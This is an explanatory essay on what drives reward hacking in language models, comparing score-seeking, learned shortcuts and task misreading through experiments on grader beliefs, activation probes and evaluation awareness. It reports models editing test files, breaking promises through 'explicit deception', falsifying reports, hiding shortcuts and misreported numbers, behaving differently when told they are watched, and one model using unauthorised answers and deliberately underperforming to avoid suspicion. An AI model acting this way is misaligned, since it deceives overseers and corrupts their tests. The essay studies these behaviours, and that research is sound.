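A language model may have learned shortcuts, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, and may use them in familiar situations without representing a score. Turner's account of reinforcement learning allows for this.

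Or the model may have misread the task and thought that passing the tests was what the user wanted. Its aim could then be good, because it would be trying to help her but mistaken about what she asked for, like a guard who believes his job is to keep the image of a diamond on the screen.

All three can produce the same code, so an experimenter has to change something about the grader and see what the model does.

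| Change | The model pursues the score | It learned particular shortcuts | It misread the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader is gone, and the model can tell | The shortcuts lose their point and stop | They continue wherever the code looks familiar | They continue, because passing tests still seems to be the job |
| The model learns that the grader rewards something else | It switches to whatever the grader now rewards | Little changes | It changes only if the news also bears on what the user wants |
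| A human reviewer replaces the test file | It looks for ways to impress the reviewer | It goes on editing test files, to no effect | It does what it takes the reviewer to be asking for |
| The user says which methods she wants | Little changes unless the grader checks | Little changes | The shortcuts stop |

The predictions about what a model does when there is no grader are the hardest to test, because a model that pursues the score will still take shortcuts if it wrongly thinks a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues note that current models do make such mistakes.

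METR's observations are evidence against misreading, since the models could tell that users wouldn't approve, but they don't rule it out in every case. A model that disavows cheating when asked may be giving the answer that raters have rewarded, so its answer is weak evidence about what it represented while writing the code.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested what happens when a model learns that its grader rewards something other than what the task asks for. Models sometimes recognise the test if the prompt states the grader's preference, which is the obvious way to convey it. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

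They therefore gave the tested model its new beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, all written by an AI model. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so that the tested model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

Telling a model only what the grader prefers turned out to give ambiguous results. Suppose a model reads that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts to write them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using them.

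To block this inference, the experimenters set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted ordinary loops, and another copy learned the reverse. With p as the share of comprehensions in the first copy's solutions and q as the share in the second's, the measure is

```
gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))
```

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. With logarithms, a strong preference still shows when the rate is already near 0% or 100%.

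They first tried this on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The measure usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The experimenters attribute this to weak training of that model, and point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader before they trained it. That is plausible, and it means that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the size of the gap in any one version.

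The main experiment compared four stages of a reinforcement learning run that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear in short programming problems and weaker or uncertain in some longer tasks.

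Choosing between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so the experimenters also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the gap is calculated from the rounded rates.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
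|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A fixed habit of using the forbidden tool can't explain a drop from 87% to 9%. Before it read any documents, the late model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so reading that the grader rewarded completion changed little. This is what one would expect if the model had already assumed that the grader did so. A second test, in which the model could complete its work only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

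Misreading doesn't explain this well either, because the documents made clear that the leadership wanted the opposite. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, then went ahead with what it called "explicit deception". The experimenters picked this transcript for its clarity, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often it does.

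They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack by rewarding any code that passed, which taught the models to edit the test files. The documents were about loops and never mentioned test files, so if the models had learned only to edit test files, their response to the documents should not have changed. On short problems, the average difference between copies in the rate of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The gpt-oss-120b result is hard to explain by a narrow habit of editing test files. That habit and a little general score-seeking would be enough to explain the Kimi result, although the documents were about OpenAI's grader and may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

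These results come from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. The extra training on documents could also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. Still, of the three explanations, only pursuit of the score predicted the late o3 model's behaviour in advance.

### Looking for the grader in the activations

If a model pursues the score, something in its activations should represent the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports a search for such representations. The researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model during its training on coding tasks. Their main tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. They applied it at 50 random points in each transcript, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of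 being graded.

Most of this awareness was passive, little more than a note that a grader existed. In some cases, the descriptions portrayed the model as considering how the grader would interpret its actions. This active kind occurred almost only in tasks where the grader was another model at high risk of being exploited. Both kinds became more common in those tasks as training went on, and the model rarely mentioned the grader in its text.

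In one episode outside this search, the code's saved history happened to contain the reference solution, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model used the solution and didn't mention this in its final report. The tool described the model's reasoning as having to look like good engineering practice rather than matching the grader. This resembles the unreported shortcuts in Google's run, with some evidence that the model had thought about what it left out.

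The tool sometimes invents things, so the researchers checked its results with probes. They took the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of versions with an added statement that someone would grade the code. They used the difference as a direction for grading. Within the high-risk tasks, transcripts that the tool had flagged lay further along that direction.

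Anthropic then pushed the model's activations the other way. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. So the model was using the state, though mainly in how it presented its work. The content of its solutions stayed largely the same, and Anthropic saw no great increase in bad behaviour.

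It is harder to say whether the state is about the grader. A model can't observe the grader before it acts, so the state can track a grader only through signs that there is one, just as R could track the diamond only through the pixels. The state might mean that someone will grade this work, or only that this text looks like training text. It was much less active in Anthropic's records of real internal use, which fits either meaning.

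The researchers also rewrote training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became rarer and the reward fell, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the training-text reading, at least for the features they edited, and it means that something besides the grader state contributes to the habits. Further evidence for a state about grading is that reward fell most when the researchers suppressed the direction built from the most specific description, in which the assistant exploits a model judge through its style. A decisive test would keep the look of the prompt fixed and vary only the evidence about whether anyone will grade the result.

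### Telling a model that someone is watching

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in an environment that tempted models to cheat. The experiment changed the description of the grader by adding one line to the prompt, which told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell from 57% to 53%.

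Fable 5.1's result is consistent with a learned shortcut. Fable 5.2's looks like pursuit of the score, but the line also hinted that conduct mattered, so it could instead have corrected a misreading. The experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding a request from the user to avoid shortcuts, then telling one group of models that the benchmark measured conduct and another that it measured only the final result. If the user's request determined the models' behavior, both groups should avoid shortcuts. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

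A low cheating rate can also easily mislead. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost perfectly honest, and the few attempts marked as cheating looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code in ways that hid what the code did. A reviewer who read only its explanations would have counted those attempts as honest.

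Other evidence shows more about how often models suspect a test than about what they do differently as a result. Anthropic's reviewers connected awareness of being tested to a particular choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. This matters because a model that suspects a test might behave better, worse or just more formally, and only some of those changes would suggest that it pursues a score.

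### Which score?

When a model pursues the score, its goal might be the grader's approval or only the number that the test program records. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for both, and their experiment doesn't distinguish them because the grader's judgement and the score it gave always went together in their documents.

The documents could describe a grader that prefers careful code but has a bug that makes it record full marks for any file with a certain name. This would distinguish a model whose goal is the grader's approval, which would write careful code, from one whose goal is the recorded mark, which would use the file name.

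One incident hints that a model had a goal other than its score. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If its only goal had been a high score on that task, it would have submitted the correct answers, unless it expected to lose the score if caught.
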